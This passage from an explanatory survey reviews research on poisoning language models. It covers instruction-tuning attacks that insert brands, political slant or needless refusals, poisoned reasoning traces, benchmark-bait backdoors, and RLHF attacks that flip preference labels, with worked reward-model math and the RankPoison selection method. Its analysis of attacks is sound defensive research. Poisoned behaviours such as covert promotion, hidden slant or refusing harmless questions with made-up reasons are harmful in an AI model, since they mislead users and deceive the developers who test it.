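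The same poison can affect models very differently. In Qiang and colleagues' experiments, 40 examples with the string "cf" produced a strong backdoor in both LLaMA 2 models and none in either Flan-T5 model. Xu and colleagues also found that rare strings made poor triggers on Flan-T5. An attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset without knowing which models will be trained on it should expect it to work on some and fail on others.

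## Poisoned answers that read like ordinary ones

Most of the attacks on instruction tuning described so far tie a trigger to a fixed verdict or to broken output. An advertiser or a propagandist would instead want a chatbot that answers questions properly while working a brand or an opinion into its answers. Teaching this requires poison that also consists of proper answers, and writing hundreds of them by hand is slow. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu et al., 2023) uses another language model to write them.

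### A request that the training data leaves out

Their method, AutoPoison, starts from an existing instruction dataset. Suppose one example asks for tips for a long drive. The attacker puts a request before the question that the answer include the word "McDonald's", and sends both to a second model, GPT-3.5-turbo in most of the experiments. The second model returns a list of tips, including a stop at McDonald's. The attacker then deletes the request and saves the original question with the new answer.

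This example pairs a question that doesn't mention McDonald's with an answer that does. A model trained on enough such examples learns to bring up the restaurant unprompted. Because the attacker picks the questions at random from the whole dataset, the brand is the main thing the poison examples have in common, and the model learns to mention it in many kinds of answers. The attack uses no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor. The attacker only needs to contribute data and never sees the victim's model.

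Shu and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of open models from Meta, in sizes of 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They trained each model on 52,000 instruction examples with answers by GPT-4, after poisoning 1% to 10% of the examples (520 to 5,200). They then asked the trained models the questions from Dolly, a set of about 15,000 examples written by people, and counted the share of answers that named McDonald's. For comparison, they made cruder poison by inserting "at McDonald's" at a random point in ordinary answers.

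The share of answers that named the brand rose with the poison rate for both kinds of poison, and AutoPoison raised it more. AutoPoison also had a greater effect on larger OPT models. At poison rates of up to 5%, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA was about as vulnerable as the largest OPT model, and its successor, LLaMA 2, was less vulnerable.

When asked for dinner party ideas, a poisoned model proposed a McDonald's theme. Shu and colleagues argue that users would struggle to notice anything wrong with such answers, but some of their other examples are less convincing. One puts McDonald's first in a list of Sweden's most famous companies. Another gives, as an unpopular opinion, the view that McDonald's is a terrible fast food chain. The hidden request was only to mention the brand, so the model learned to do that whether or not the result was accurate or flattering.

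The researchers also tried an obscure restaurant name, an invented brand and a link to a video. All three worked, and the invented brand appeared most often. The model reproduced the link exactly and described it as a video or a recipe, depending on the question.

In a second attack, the hidden request was for GPT-3.5-turbo to explain why it could not answer. Models trained on these responses refused harmless questions and gave reasons. One refused to name the largest US state on the grounds that it had no access to real-time information. AutoPoison produced many more of these reasoned refusals than repeating a single stock refusal across the poison examples did. However, the comparison favours AutoPoison, because the researchers counted only refusals that gave a reason and the stock refusal gave no specific one.

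Shu and colleagues report that poisoning barely changed their models' results on standard tests, but one of these tests, MMLU, could hardly have shown any damage to the 1.3-billion-parameter model. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, and the model scored 25.4% before poisoning, about what guessing would achieve.

### What "clean-label" means when many answers are correct

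One way to check whether poison looks ordinary is to measure its perplexity, which is how unpredictable a language model finds a text. For a text of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, it is

$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\right)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4. Clumsy or garbled text usually has a higher perplexity than fluent text.

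Shu and colleagues calculated perplexity with Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. The clean answers averaged 3.90, AutoPoison's brand answers 4.86 and its refusals 3.68, so the refusals were more predictable than the clean answers. The crude poison was less predictable, at 7.38 for the inserted phrase and 8.32 for the stock refusal. However, the inserted phrase scored slightly higher than AutoPoison, 0.58 against 0.51, on a measure of how closely an answer's meaning matches its question. Inserting two words leaves the rest of a good answer intact, while AutoPoison replaces the whole answer.

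Fendley and colleagues call poison clean-label if a human labeller would find it correctly labelled. This test works for a picture of a stop sign, which has one correct label, but it is harder to apply to a request for travel tips, which has many good answers. Shu and colleagues therefore use a weaker test, calling their poison clean-label if the answer is grammatical and meaningful. This excludes random words but allows bad answers.

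A refusal that fluently explains why a chatbot cannot name the largest US state meets Shu and colleagues' definition, but a careful labeller would mark it wrong because the chatbot can name it. When the researchers had GPT-4 rate the second model's output on a standard set of test questions, clean answers averaged 8.07 out of 10, answers with the brand 7.95 and refusals 4.36. The brand answers would therefore come close to meeting the stricter definition, while many of the refusals would fail it. Individual ratings varied widely in all three groups, so a low rating would not reliably identify a poisoned answer.

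Opinions are even harder to label. An accurate answer about a policy can focus on either its drawbacks or its benefits. If 50 answers all dwell on the drawbacks, a model trained on them is likely to learn the slant, even though no single answer is wrong. A reviewer who reads the examples one at a time could approve them all. To notice the attack, the reviewer would have to compare the answers about that policy.

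### A hidden instruction for one topic

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, developed an attack that slants answers on one topic and leaves the rest alone. The attacker chooses a topic and an instruction, such as to describe the topic negatively. The trained model should then act as if every prompt on that topic ended with the instruction. If $X_t$ is the set of prompts on the topic, $p$ is the instruction and $x \oplus p$ is the prompt with the instruction added, the attacker wants the model $M$ to behave as follows:

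$$M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the answer to } x \oplus p & \text{if } x \in X_t \\ \text{the answer to } x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Yan and colleagues call $p$ a virtual prompt because nobody types it. The trigger is the topic of the question, so ordinary users set it off without knowing, and the attacker needs no access to the model once it is in use.

The poison examples resemble AutoPoison's, except that every question is about the topic. ChatGPT wrote the questions, and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 answered them with the instruction attached to each one. The researchers then removed the instruction. They replaced 520 of the 52,000 examples in Alpaca's training data (1%) with these poisoned ones, and trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Alpaca on the result.

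To test it, they asked 200 new questions about each topic, and ChatGPT judged which answers were negative. They also tried putting the instruction in an unpoisoned model's prompt, and poisoning the data with AutoPoison. The table shows the percentage of negative answers.

| Topic | No poison | No poison, instruction typed in | AutoPoison, 1% | Virtual Prompt Injection, 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
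| Joe Biden | 0.0 | 11.0 | 10.5 | 44.5 |
| OpenAI | 6.0 | 21.0 | 34.5 | 72.0 |
| Abortion | 10.0 | 25.5 | 22.0 | 32.0 |

The poison worked better than giving Alpaca the instruction directly, largely because Alpaca is not very good at following such instructions. When given the same instruction, text-davinci-003, the model that had written the poison, gave 44.0%, 76.5% and 34.0% negative answers. The poisoned Alpaca came close to all three figures, so the poison had nearly the full effect of an instruction Alpaca had never seen. AutoPoison's figures were lower, but it uses questions drawn at random from the dataset, few of which would have involved the topic, so the comparison doesn't show that it is a weaker method in general.

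Much less poison was enough to change the answers about Biden. With 26 poisoned examples, or 0.05% of the training data, 26% of the answers were negative, and with 52 examples, 40% were. The share stopped rising above 520 examples. Yan and colleagues suggest that some questions, such as which president Biden served under, leave little room for a slant. They also trained a model on questions about Biden with ordinary answers, and only 0.5% of its answers were negative, so the effect came from the slant and not from training on more questions about Biden.

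GPT-4's average rating of the answers fell only from 5.1 to 5.0 out of 10 on other topics, but from 7.3 to 5.3 on questions about Biden. Its rating of text-davinci-003's answers fell by a similar amount when the researchers typed in the instruction, which suggests that GPT-4 was marking down the bias itself. Yan and colleagues also read the answers themselves and found the bias hard to identify without consulting other sources.

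They suggest that abortion was the hardest topic to slant because the pretraining data contains so much discussion of it, whereas OpenAI was relatively new. Shu and colleagues' result with the invented brand fits this explanation, since a model has no earlier associations with such a brand. Neither paper tested the idea directly.

Yan and colleagues also used the method to make the model add a harmless line to any Python code it wrote. With 520 poisoned examples, the line appeared in 39.6% of Python solutions and 3.0% of Java solutions. This behaviour took more poison to plant than a slant did, and fewer than about 260 examples had no effect. It was also weaker in a 13-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one, while the slant was about as strong in both. The researchers suggest that an irrelevant line of code acts like noise in the training data, and that larger models are less affected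 by noise. Model size is clearly not the only factor, because Li and colleagues tested models of 1 to 4 billion parameters in 2026 at the same poison rate, and these added a similar line to most of their Python answers.

Yan and colleagues also poisoned a commercial model, GPT-3.5-turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. It then gave negative answers to 29% of questions about Biden, compared with 0.5% for a clean model.

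### Models trained on political slant

Researchers have also trained models on political opinions more broadly. *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024) trained LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters and GPT-3.5 on 1,000 pairs from IdeoINST, a collection of politically slanted questions and answers it introduced, and then measured the models' political bias. GPT-3.5, the more capable of the two, shifted further. Even 100 pairs were enough to shift a model's bias across topics.

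The figure of 100 is not directly comparable with Yan and colleagues' 52. In the main IdeoINST experiment, all 1,000 training examples came from the slanted collection, whereas Yan and colleagues hid their 52 among almost 52,000 ordinary ones. Their study therefore shows what a contributor to a large dataset could do, while the IdeoINST results apply better to a company that further trains a finished model on a small dataset from a single source. The lack of ordinary examples may also explain why the IdeoINST bias spread across topics, while Yan and colleagues' slant stayed within its target topic.

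Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, replaced the usual division into left and right with a range of positions from progressive left to conservative right. They trained Phi-2, Mistral and Llama-3 on tasks including answering political questions, ranking statements, filling gaps in party manifestos and interpreting bills from the US Congress. Training moved the models much closer to the intended position, and explicit instructions in the prompt changed the results only slightly further. This study also used a dataset that was slanted as a whole, so it shows how finely someone can set a model's politics but does not show how few examples an outsider would need.

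### Poisoning one kind of task

Wan and colleagues found that poison confined to two tasks had almost no effect on other tasks. This is a drawback for an attacker who wants to break everything, but it helps one who wants to affect a single task and go unnoticed elsewhere. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for these targeted attacks, in which the task itself is the trigger. For example, the model might mention a certain country in any poem it writes from a title, and behave normally otherwise. In this benchmark, the attacker can add examples to the dataset but cannot change the model, the training method or the order of the data.

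Sun and colleagues tested 12 open models from five families, with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They trained each on 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks plus 10 poison examples from the target task. GPT-4o wrote the poisoned answers. A second model scored how naturally the planted word fitted in, and the researchers kept the best of up to three attempts.

The attack planted a year, an animal, a place or a person's name in each poisoned answer. The planted item was either one fixed word or any word from a category, such as the countries of Central America, and it appeared either once or five times per answer, which makes 16 versions of the attack. For poems, the attack success rate averaged 38.8% over all versions and models. The best version for each model exceeded 70% in 11 of the 12 models, and the highest result was 91.5%, for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 with a category of years and five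 mentions per answer. The average is a better guide to what an attacker could expect, since someone without access to the victim's model could not try all 16 versions on it and pick the best.

Mentioning the planted word five times per example instead of once roughly doubled the success rate. Categories worked better than fixed words for calendar years, but fixed words worked far better for people's names, which have less in common with one another. Success fell from 34% for 100-word answers to 12% for 1,000-word answers. The planted words appeared in 0.47% of answers to other tasks on average, though the averages for Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were above 1%.

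Two details of the design make the attack look easier than it might be in practice. The clean data contained no examples of the target task, so every poem in the training set was poisoned and none taught the model to leave out the planted word. Ten poison examples would probably achieve less in a dataset with hundreds of ordinary poems. Sun and colleagues also describe their poison as indistinguishable from ordinary examples, yet they wrote the planted words in capital letters. A person reading the data would probably notice a poem that contains GUATEMALA five times.

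### Poison in the reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers teach this partly by instruction tuning on reasoning traces, which are worked solutions that can run to thousands of tokens. Developers often download these traces from public collections. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who publishes such a collection after altering a few of the traces but none of the questions or final answers. The attacker doesn't know which model the developer will train or with what settings.

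In one experiment, the attacker wants the model to recommend an invented textbook, *The Organic Chemist*, to people who ask how to study chemistry. A reasoning model first answers questions about study materials, with a hidden request to recommend the book. Another model then merges that reasoning into the traces for ordinary chemistry problems, so that they cite the book before reaching the correct answer.

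Chaudhari and colleagues altered 10 of 1,000 traces and trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on the resulting set. For a programming test, they altered 200 of 20,000 traces. The table shows how often the trained model did what they intended on 100 new questions.

| Altered traces | New questions about | Planted behaviour | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemistry problems | Chemistry study materials | Recommends the invented textbook | 79.0% |
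| Chemistry problems | Chemistry concepts | Describes aromaticity, a property of many ring-shaped molecules, as limited to those resembling benzene | 43.0% |
| Chemistry problems | Online privacy | Recommends a particular VPN service | 69.0% |
| Chemistry problems | Online privacy | Overstates the anonymity that VPNs provide | 22.0% |
| Varied programming problems | Collecting data from websites | Uses the wrong name for a code library | 98% |

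False ideas were harder to plant than recommendations. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that a false idea has to compete with correct information from pretraining, and Yan and colleagues give a similar explanation for their results on abortion. Letting the model reason for longer didn't reliably weaken the attack. The success rate for the false idea fell by 12% as the reasoning limit was raised from 512 to 2,048 tokens, but it rose again at 4,096 tokens and above. The success rate for recommendations stayed at around 80% throughout. Later DPO training on clean mathematical preferences weakened the attack in a smaller model but did not remove it.

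Chaudhari and colleagues claim that poison in chemistry problems can change a model's advice about privacy, a subject they describe as absent from the training data. The questions do not mention privacy, but the altered reasoning traces do. One example chemistry trace compares choosing reagents with protecting research data online. The model could therefore have learned to link privacy with the VPN service directly from those passages. The experiment still shows that a stray passage in a reasoning trace can affect the final answers to other questions, but this is easier to explain than a transfer from chemistry to privacy.

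Chaudhari and colleagues also use "clean-label" in another sense, to mean that the final answers are correct. A developer who checked only those answers would find nothing wrong, but one who read the reasoning would find an advertisement for a VPN service in the middle of a chemistry problem.

The model also scored higher on benchmarks after training on the poisoned data than it did before any training on reasoning traces. Its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 78.0% to 88.2%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score rose from 39.4% to 51.0% with the VPN recommendation and to 45.5% with the false claim about anonymity. In a separate test, the scores stayed about the same as the researchers added more poison, so the improvement came from the reasoning data in general and not from the poison. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters got worse at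 the benchmarks after training on this data.

### Data that developers want to use

These attacks work only if a developer chooses to train on the poisoned data, and better benchmark scores would be a good reason to do so. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) built this incentive into an attack they call BenchDoor. It succeeds only if training on the data both raises the model's score on a public benchmark and plants a backdoor.

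In the simplest version, the attacker publishes a poisoned training set and leaves the benchmark unchanged. Wu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 (3 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (4 billion). Each pair of figures in the table lists Qwen first and Gemma second.

| Benchmark | Trigger | Planted behaviour | Poison rate | Rise in benchmark score, in points | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
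| MMLU (exam questions) | Option letters in parentheses | Chooses the first option | 5% | 2.3 and 3.6 | 95.8% and 100% |
| TweetEval (sentiment of tweets) | Text about AI | Labels it negative | 10% | 17.4 and 20.6 | 99.7% and 100% |
| FalseReject (harmless requests on sensitive subjects) | Two of those subjects | Refuses to answer | 2% | 37.3 and 36.4 | 91.7% and 99.7% |

A benchmark can miss the damage, as FalseReject did here. FalseReject measures whether a model answers harmless requests that sound risky, and the training data taught the models to refuse fewer of them. The data also taught the models to refuse harmless requests on two subjects, but the version of the benchmark used in this test excluded those subjects, so the score went up.

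In other versions, the attacker creates the benchmark itself and poisons its test questions, and the developer trains on those questions to get a better score. The developer might use the questions directly, have another model paraphrase them, or paraphrase them and then discard any paraphrases too close to the originals. The attack worked in all three cases, with a success rate of at least 90.3% even after paraphrasing and filtering. The choice of trigger mattered because paraphrasing completely removed rare strings of letters but nearly always kept a question's topic. In a final version, the attacker controls both the training set and the benchmark, and adds a cue to both that helps the model find the right answers.

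All 30 combinations of version, benchmark and model raised the benchmark score, and the attack success rate was never below 82.3%. The attack was much weaker when the poison consisted of preference pairs for DPO, with a success rate of at most 30%.

Wu and colleagues call their poison "dirty-label" because each poisoned answer differs from the correct one. How noticeable the difference would be depends on the task. Anyone who knows the answer to an exam question can see that the first option is wrong, but a refusal to discuss a sensitive subject might look like ordinary caution.

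The rise in scores is weaker evidence that developers would use the data. Wu and colleagues did not measure adoption, and they ran each combination only once. For MMLU and TweetEval, they compared the trained models with the same models before any extra training, a baseline that almost any suitable dataset would have improved on. A developer would be more likely to compare the poisoned dataset with competing datasets. More poison reduced the gain on clean benchmarks, so a clean dataset of similar quality would have the advantage.

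## How falsified rankings change a reward model

An annotator who falsifies rankings cannot add text to the dataset, so any effect on the reward model must come from answers already in it.

### One flipped label

Take the pen question again, where the annotator preferred a brief answer to a long digression on ink. Suppose that the reward model, partway through training, gives the brief answer a reward of 1.5 and the digression 0.5, so the margin $m$ is 1. With the true label, the Bradley-Terry loss for this pair is $-\log\sigma(1)$, or 0.313. If the annotator swaps the labels, the margin changes sign and the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(-1)$, or 1.313. The flip adds exactly the margin to the loss, whatever the margin is:

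$$-\log\sigma(-m) = \log(1+e^{m}) = m + \log(1+e^{-m}) = m - \log\sigma(m)$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin $m$ is $-(1-\sigma(m))$ for the true label and $\sigma(m)$ for the flipped one. At a margin of 1, the two gradients are −0.269 and +0.731. Training moves against the gradient, so the true label widens the margin a little and the flipped label narrows it considerably.

| Margin | Loss, true label | Loss, flipped label | Gradient, true label | Gradient, flipped label |
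| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 2.127 | 0.127 | −0.881 | +0.119 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | −0.500 | +0.500 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 1.313 | −0.269 | +0.731 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 3.049 | −0.047 | +0.953 |

The two gradients differ by exactly 1 in every row, but their relative sizes change with the margin. At a margin of 3, the reward model already ranks the pair correctly, so the true label has little effect. A flipped label on the same pair has almost its full effect, about as much as 20 true labels.

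Training changes the margin only by changing the network's weights, and which weights change depends on how the two answers differ. In a linear reward model, for example, the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and one flip shifts the gradient by the difference between the two answers' features. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) describe this constant shift in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* and prove a similar result for a simplified form of DPO. If the brief answer and the digression are equally accurate and polite, the flip mostly changes the weight on length.

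### Scattered flips and concentrated flips

Suppose that a dataset contains many pairs like the pen question, that honest annotators always prefer the brief answer, and that an attacker flips a share $q$ of the labels. The average gradient is then

$$-(1-q)\,(1-\sigma(m)) + q\,\sigma(m) = \sigma(m) - (1-q)$$

This is zero when $\sigma(m) = 1-q$, or $m = \log\frac{1-q}{q}$. If the attacker flips 5% of the labels, the margin settles at 2.94. The reward model is less confident than it would have been without the flips, but it still ranks the brief answer higher. The margin falls to zero only when the attacker flips the labels on half of these pairs.

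Honest annotators also disagree with one another, so the direction of the flips matters. If 52% of them prefer the brief answer and someone flips 5% of the labels at random, the share only falls to 51.8%, because some flips go each way. Random flips can bring a majority closer to half but cannot overturn it unless they affect more than half of the labels. If the same number of flips all favour the digression, the share falls to 47% and the order reverses. A small group of annotators can therefore decide close comparisons if they all favour the same answer.

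A trigger can make a small number of flipped labels decisive even when the honest annotators all agree. Suppose 50 of 10,000 preference pairs contain the phrase "for my desk" and have flipped labels. The poison rate is only 0.5%, but the reward model's behavior on prompts with that phrase depends on the share of flipped labels among the pairs that contain it. The table shows how this share changes if honest pairs also contain the phrase.

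| Honest pairs with the phrase | Flipped share of all pairs with the phrase | Margin at which the pulls balance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | None, it keeps falling |
| 25 | 67% | −0.69 |
| 50 | 50% | 0 |
| 450 | 10% | 2.20 |

The reward model learns about the phrase only from the 50 flipped pairs if no honest pairs contain it, but 450 honest pairs would outweigh those flips as much as they would outweigh random errors. An attacker who can write prompts would therefore choose a rare phrase, but an annotator who can only rank answers has to find a phrase or topic that is already rare in the data and receive most of the pairs that contain it.

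The last column also assumes that the reward model can treat prompts containing the phrase separately. A weight on the phrase isn't enough for this, because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the weight would change both rewards equally and cancel out of the margin. Such a weight was enough in the linear sentiment classifier that Wan and colleagues analysed, but the reward model has to learn that the phrase reverses the usual order of good and bad answers. Neural networks can learn this. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) found that, at a poison rate of 10%, a reward model kept its accuracy on ordinary pairs but lost it when the trigger was present.

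### An early demonstration

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023) present *BadGPT* as the first backdoor attack on the reinforcement-learning stage of language-model training. They used DistilBERT, a small network, as the reward model and the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 as the language model. They used IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, in place of human preferences. The trigger was the string "cf", and the poison rate was 10%.

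The poisoned reward model was 92.47% accurate on clean data, compared with 92.72% for an unpoisoned one, and its attack success rate was 97.23%. GPT-2, trained with the poisoned reward model, correctly classified a scathing review as negative, but adding "cf" to the prompt changed its output to "positive". The attack success rate on GPT-2 was 98.37%, so the backdoor carried over from the reward model to the language model.

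The demonstration used easy conditions. Sentiment labels have a right answer, which real preferences often lack. Shi and colleagues also assumed an attacker who controls the whole training process and releases the resulting model or reward model, which is much more than an annotator could do. The paper gives no success rate for an unpoisoned model for comparison.

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang and colleagues object that annotators could seldom add such a trigger, and that a string like "cf" would stand out in the data. They instead studied what an attacker could achieve by flipping labels alone. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) later made triggers less conspicuous by replacing the fixed word with a class of phrasings that share an emotional tone, but they still added text to the prompts.

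### Choosing which rankings to flip

The dataset's annotators had judged which of two answers was less harmful. RankPoison flips these labels on pairs chosen to teach the reward model to favour long answers while disturbing its other judgements as little as possible. The attacker wants the longer answers to remain harmless, because a model that suddenly gave harmful ones would attract attention.

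The selection has three steps. The first keeps only the pairs in which the rejected answer is longer than the chosen one, so that every flip rewards length. The second is a quality filter. For each remaining pair, the attacker calculates how much a flip would change the loss of a reward model trained on clean data:

$$\text{QFS}(x,y^+,y^-) = \left|-\log\sigma\left(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\right) + \log\sigma\left(r(x,y^-)-r(x,y^+)\right)\right| = \left|r(x,y^-)-r(x,y^+)\right|$$

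The two logarithms are the losses before and after the flip. They differ by the margin, so the score is the size of the margin. The attacker keeps the pairs with the lowest scores, whose two responses have the closest rewards, up to 25% of the whole dataset.

The third step ranks the survivors by the difference in length, measured in tokens:

$$\text{MDS}(x,y^+,y^-) = \text{len}(y^-)-\text{len}(y^+)$$

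The attacker flips the pairs with the largest differences until 5% of the dataset is flipped. The next table shows these steps for three invented pairs.

| Pair | Length, chosen and rejected | Reward, chosen and rejected | QFS | MDS | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40 and 130 tokens | 1.2 and 0.9 | 0.3 | 90 | Flipped |
| B | 35 and 150 tokens | 2.5 and −1.0 | 3.5 | 115 | Removed by the filter |
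| C | 60 and 70 tokens | 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.1 | 10 | Passes the filter, but the difference in length is too small |

Flipping pair A raises the loss from 0.554 to 0.854. The answers in pair B differ more in length, but the rejected one is much worse, so flipping the pair would also teach the reward model to favour bad answers. In terms of the linear reward model, RankPoison selects pairs whose answers differ greatly in length and little in everything else. Such flips are also easy to mistake for differences in taste.

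### What RankPoison did to a language model

Wang and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA-7B, which they first trained on Alpaca's instruction data. They trained the reward model on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of about 330,000 preference pairs, using only its labels for harmlessness. Flipping 5% of these labels affects about 16,500 pairs. They then trained the language model with PPO.

The researchers compared RankPoison with an unpoisoned model and with random flips. They drew the random flips only from pairs whose rejected answer was longer, so these flips also all favoured length. To measure harmfulness, they counted the answers that a separate moderation model rated more likely than not to be harmful.

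| Flipped labels | Test pairs where the reward model scores the longer answer higher | Average answer, in tokens | Answers longer than the unpoisoned model's | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.52% | 63.10 | – | 7.41% |
| Random flips, 5% | 46.06% | 73.51 | 57.09% | 13.65% |
| RankPoison, 5% | 50.17% | 85.63 | 73.10% | 9.90% |

RankPoison made the average answer 36% longer, about twice the effect of random flips. The change in the reward model was modest. The clean model usually scored the shorter answer higher, and the poisoned model had only lost this tendency. Random flips moved the share in the first column by 4.5 percentage points, close to the 5 expected from the number of flipped labels. RankPoison moved it by 8.7, so choosing which pairs to flip nearly doubled the effect of each flip on this measure.

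The harmfulness results support using the filter, though less strongly than the paper suggests. The share of harmful answers rose by a third with RankPoison, although Wang and colleagues write that it keeps good safety performance. The share nearly doubled with random flips, presumably because many of them marked clearly worse answers as better. When the researchers ran RankPoison without the filter, answers averaged 116.12 tokens and 16.67% were harmful. The filter therefore limited the harm, but it also removed more than half of the increase in length.

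A developer who tested only the reward model would have missed much of this effect. The reward model ranked the safer answer higher in 69.92% of test pairs when trained without poison and in 69.86% when trained with randomly flipped rankings, yet the language model trained with the second reward model gave almost twice as many harmful answers. Wang and colleagues leave this mismatch as an open question.

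With 1% of labels flipped, fewer than half of the poisoned model's answers were longer than the unpoisoned model's, and Wang and colleagues conclude that RankPoison needs to flip at least 3%. The effect also weakened above 5%, because when the attacker flips more of the pairs that pass the filter, the third step has to include pairs with smaller differences in length.

The results on other models and data were mixed. With the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, 73.69% of answers became longer, and with the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, 69.11% did. On OPT-6.7B, 50.20% did, so by this measure the attack had no effect, although the average answer grew by six tokens. The researchers count this result as a success because random flips did worse. They also flipped labels to favour answers with more exclamation marks, and the rate at which exclamation marks appeared in the model's answers rose from 1.70%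 to 76.31%.

### "How" as a trigger

In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues flipped labels only on pairs whose question contained the word "How". The annotator does not need to add this trigger, because many users' questions already contain it. The researchers appear to have kept the poison rate at 5% of the whole dataset. If so, more than a fifth of the pairs containing "How" had flipped labels, since fewer than a quarter of all pairs contained the word. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result before and after poisoning.

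| Measure | Questions with "How" | Other questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model scores the longer answer higher | 32.89% → 64.82% | 43.55% → 44.32% |
| Average answer, in tokens | 65.27 → 80.82 | 62.26 → 71.09 |
| Answers longer than the unpoisoned model's | 70.15% | 54.37% |
| Harmful answers | 1.87% → 2.61% | 8.49% → 14.26% |

The reward model learned the trigger almost perfectly. Its scores changed greatly for questions with "How" and hardly at all for other questions. The language model learned the trigger much less precisely, so the result was not a backdoor in the strict sense. Its answers to questions without the trigger also became about 9 tokens longer, more than half of the increase for questions with the trigger, and harmful answers became more common mainly for questions without it.

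### Whether longer answers matter

Wang and colleagues chose length because companies commonly charge for models by the token, so longer answers cost users and providers more. At $10 per million tokens, an extra 22.5 tokens per answer would add only $225 to the cost of a million answers. A provider with billions of requests would notice the expense, but it would also notice the longer answers and could limit their length with a setting or an instruction.

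It is also unclear whether users would object to the longer answers. When GPT-4 compared the two models' answers for helpfulness, it preferred the RankPoison model's on 17.78% of questions and the unpoisoned model's on 11.61%, and rated them equal on the rest. Language models used as judges may favour long answers, but there is no sign in this comparison that the extra text made the answers worse.

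Length is therefore better understood as a convenient measure than as a serious harm, since a program can count tokens without anyone judging the answer. More generally, the experiment shows that false rankings can change a trait that the annotators were not asked to judge and that a safety test would not examine.

Length is also an unusually easy trait to change, because nearly every pair of answers differs in length and the attacker has many pairs to choose from. Exclamation marks are rarer but just as superficial. An annotator who wanted the model to recommend the Larkwell pen would probably find no answer in the dataset that mentions it, and flipping rankings could not then teach the model the name. An annotator who wanted to favour an existing brand or a political slant might find some suitable pairs, but far fewer than RankPoison had.

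### Promoting or demoting one answer

Four of the five members of that team also worked on *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which studies attackers with a narrower goal. They want one particular answer to receive a high reward (promotion) or a low one (demotion). As in RankPoison, they can only flip labels. The Wu on this paper is not the Wu behind BenchDoor.

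Their simplest method selects pairs by similarity. To promote an answer $c$, the attacker measures the distance $d(c,y^-)$ between $c$ and the rejected answer $y^-$ in every pair, then flips the pairs with the smallest distances. The distance can be the difference between the two answers' rewards or between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. If the rejected answer is $c$ itself, the distance is zero and the flip makes $c$ the preferred answer. To demote an answer, the attacker flips the pairs whose chosen answers are closest to it. The researchers also developed a method based on gradients, but it required too much computation for a reward model built on a language model.

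The test of similarity used LLaMA-7B and a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with 30,000 pairs. Promotion targeted the answer that a clean reward model scored lowest, and demotion targeted the one it scored highest. These should be the hardest cases. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, about 90 pairs, was enough for a 100% success rate in both directions. The reward model's accuracy on test pairs barely fell.

Wu and colleagues attribute this to repetition in the dataset. The dataset covers a limited set of prompts and answers, so the same answer appears in many comparisons. An attacker who flips most of the comparisons that an answer lost can make it win nearly all of its comparisons. The arithmetic is the same as for a trigger, since 90 flips are a tiny share of the dataset but can be most of the evidence about one answer.

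The 0.3% figure comes from a single training run, whereas the researchers repeated their other experiments five times, and it describes only the reward model. They also trained a language model against a poisoned reward model, this time with a target answer chosen at random. Without poison, the language model gave that answer to its prompt less than 1% of the time.

| Labels flipped | Flipped pairs out of 30,000 | How often the language model chose the target answer |
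| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 300 | 93% |
| 3% | 900 | 93.5% |
| 5% | 1,500 | 99% |

The lowest poisoning rate reported to affect the language model is thus 1%, not 0.3%. RankPoison failed to lengthen answers at 1%. Much of the difference comes from the attacks' goals, since RankPoison has to change a general habit that hundreds of thousands of honest labels also affect, while promotion targets only one answer. This narrow goal also limits what promotion can achieve, and the experiment does not show that the language model changed its answers to other prompts.

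In the other experiments by Wu and colleagues, the attack's success also depended heavily on the data. When the attacker flipped 5% of the labels, the best attack succeeded completely on product recommendations based on Amazon reviews, but its success rate on Atari games was just under 50%. For two of three simulated robots, the success rate was only slightly above 50% even with 10% of the labels flipped.

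### What an annotator would need to know

Wang and colleagues criticised earlier attacks for giving annotators unrealistic powers, but RankPoison also gives the attacker powers an annotator lacks. The attacker must read the whole dataset, score every pair with a reward model trained on clean labels to find the best 5%, and then change the labels of those pairs wherever they appear. They acknowledge that access to the full dataset is a worst-case assumption.

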